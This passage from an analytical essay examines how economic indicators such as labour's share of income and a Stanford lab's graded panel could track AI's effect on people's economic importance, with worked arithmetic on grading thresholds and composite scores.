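| 1 July 2026 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

There are more mild and strong grades than chance would produce, but the series are not independent. For instance, a boom in software spending raises two of them at once. The lab sees "no decisive evidence" of transformation in either result.

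Only real interest rates changed grade between May and July, from neutral to mild. In both versions the Stanford Digital Economy Lab used the same rule and described rates as elevated but not decisively outside their historical range, so the reading probably moved just past the 80th percentile. A small change near a cutoff can therefore change a grade, as it can change a status band in the Delegation Curve, but here a reader can see which series moved.

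### Why an old trend counts as strong evidence

Unusually, the rule centres the simulated range on 2010. Suppose that capital's share was 40% in 2010 and has since risen by 0.3 points a year, the same rate as before 2010, to 44.8% in 2026. Leaving logits aside, suppose also that the 95th percentile is 3 points above the centre of the range.

Range centred on 2010: cut-off 40 + 3 = 43%, so 44.8% is strong evidence

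Range centred on the extended trend: cut-off 44.8 + 3 = 47.8%, so 44.8% is neutral

The lab chose 2010 so that the persistence of a trend would count as evidence. If machines gradually take over production, capital's share should climb towards 100%, and a test for acceleration alone would miss a steady climb. Counting persistence matters even more for gradual disempowerment, because a slow loss may never depart from its trend.

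However, the rule can't distinguish a trend that AI drives from one that began long before. The lab's own comments describe both of the series with strong grades as continuing their historical upward trends. "Strong evidence" therefore means that a series is well above its 2010 level in the direction that AI would push it, whatever the cause. The June version described the indicators as consistent with takeoff but not necessarily proof of it.

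### Capital's share as a measure of people's economic importance

Labour's share of income is the part workers receive as wages and benefits, and capital's share is the rest, which goes to profits, rent and interest. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows labour's share falling from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026. The second-quarter figure of 52.8% was the lowest since the series began in 1947.

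Few candidates have a record that long. The definition is simple, and anyone can download the quarterly series from FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). It also has decades of room left. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* gives 63.9% for the first quarter of 2000, so at the average pace since then labour's share would be about 40% in 2056:

(63.9 − 52.8) / 26.25 ≈ 0.42 points a year

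52.8 − 30 × 0.42 ≈ 40%

The series has a plausible link to influence too, through governments' dependence on taxes from wages.

Labour's share of income is hard to use as a measure of AI's effect because so much else moves it. The share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so most of the fall since 2000 came before ChatGPT. GDN Online attributes the long decline to forces such as weaker unions and globalisation. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a November speech in which the Federal Reserve's Barr gave three explanations from research: technology that reduces demand for workers, industries with fewer competitors, and weaker bargaining power. He added that some of the fall reflects changes in how statisticians assign income, though a decline remains after adjustments. If the loan office's owner also works there, for example, statisticians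 have to decide how to split her income between pay and profit. Definitions also affect the level. Common Dreams cites official data that put workers' share of national income at 54.7% in the same quarter.

Scheid (2026) credits AI with part of the rise in productivity that has accompanied the fall in workers' share of income. But Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports that the economist Gregory Daco thinks the productivity gains so far predate AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion and find only small effects on jobs. That view seems the better reading of the long decline. Barr noted, however, that the fall had been particularly steep over the past year, and the series alone can't show whether AI is the reason.

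Labour's share can also understate a large handover of work. Suppose that an economy pays £60 to workers and £40 to capital, and software takes over tasks that used to cost £10 in wages and does them for £0.30. If firms keep the savings as profit, labour's share falls to 50%. If competition forces them to cut prices instead, customers have £9.70 to spend on other things. If 60% of that spending ends up as wages:

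(50 + 0.6 × 9.70) / 100 ≈ 55.8%

Both cases involve the same amount of delegation, but labour's share falls by ten points in one and about four in the other.

An economy-wide share is slow to register changes among small groups. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also tracks jobs at 25,000 American firms, using records from the payroll company ADP. Since November 2022, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI has grown by 1.1% a year, against 2.0% in the least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it has fallen by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations. Those workers were 7.4% of the sample, and the most exposed occupations had 38.3% of all jobs. If young workers were spread across occupations like everyone else:

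7.4% × 38.3% ≈ 2.8% of employment

2.8% × 3.8% ≈ 0.1% of employment lost a year

Such a loss would barely show in labour's share, even if it meant that few people were learning a trade. Employment of young workers also fell, or grew more slowly, in occupations where more of the Claude use counted as automation, while augmentation showed no clear relationship. This is one of the few results that connect a usage log to people's place in the economy, but the cause is disputed. One study attributes the fall in junior hiring to remote work, and a Danish study found that changes at firms were unrelated to whether the firms encouraged AI use.

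Income from capital also goes to people. If everyone lived on dividends from AI companies, labour's share of income could be close to zero, and people's influence would depend on who controlled the companies' stock. In the United States, according to the survey Barr cited, the richest tenth of households own nearly three quarters of the wealth and the poorest half own about 2%. A shift towards capital would therefore move income, and probably influence, from many people to a few well before people in general lost either.

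Two of Stanford's other indicators come closer to whether production needs people. They follow a dollar of spending down the whole supply chain to find how much ends up with capital. If 30 cents of each dollar spent on a laptop goes to the assembler's capital, 20 cents to its workers and 50 cents to parts makers, who pay 60% of their income to capital:

0.30 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 60% to capital

At 100%, machines would build machines without human labour. The figure for electronics is flat or slightly falling, and the highest figure for any sector is below its earlier peak.

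### One number or twelve grades

A single number reaches more people. Labour's share made the general news in CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy*, and it's hard to imagine a similar headline about six neutral grades, four mild and two strong. The lab could turn its grades into a score by giving one point for mild evidence and two for strong, out of a possible 24:

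May: (3 × 1 + 2 × 2) / 24 ≈ 29%

July: (4 × 1 + 2 × 2) / 24 ≈ 33%

The public would then hear that transformation had advanced by four points, when the only change was that interest rates had crossed a threshold. They would not hear that capital's share is high while growth, productivity and the supply-chain measures look ordinary. That contrast is the most useful information in the panel, because explosive growth driven by AI should eventually move all of these measures, whereas weaker unions could raise capital's share alone.

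A panel's weakness in public debate is that people can quote whichever part suits them. An alarmed reader can cite the two strong grades and an unconcerned reader the six neutral ones, and both would be accurate. A fixed grading rule limits this only if people report the whole panel.

But labour's share and the concentration of carbon dioxide are clear because each measures one thing, and an average of nine domains does not. A project that wants a composite could publish the range of values that reasonable weights produce. In the two-domain example, the headline would be "between 35 and 65" instead of 50, and readers would see immediately that the domains disagree.
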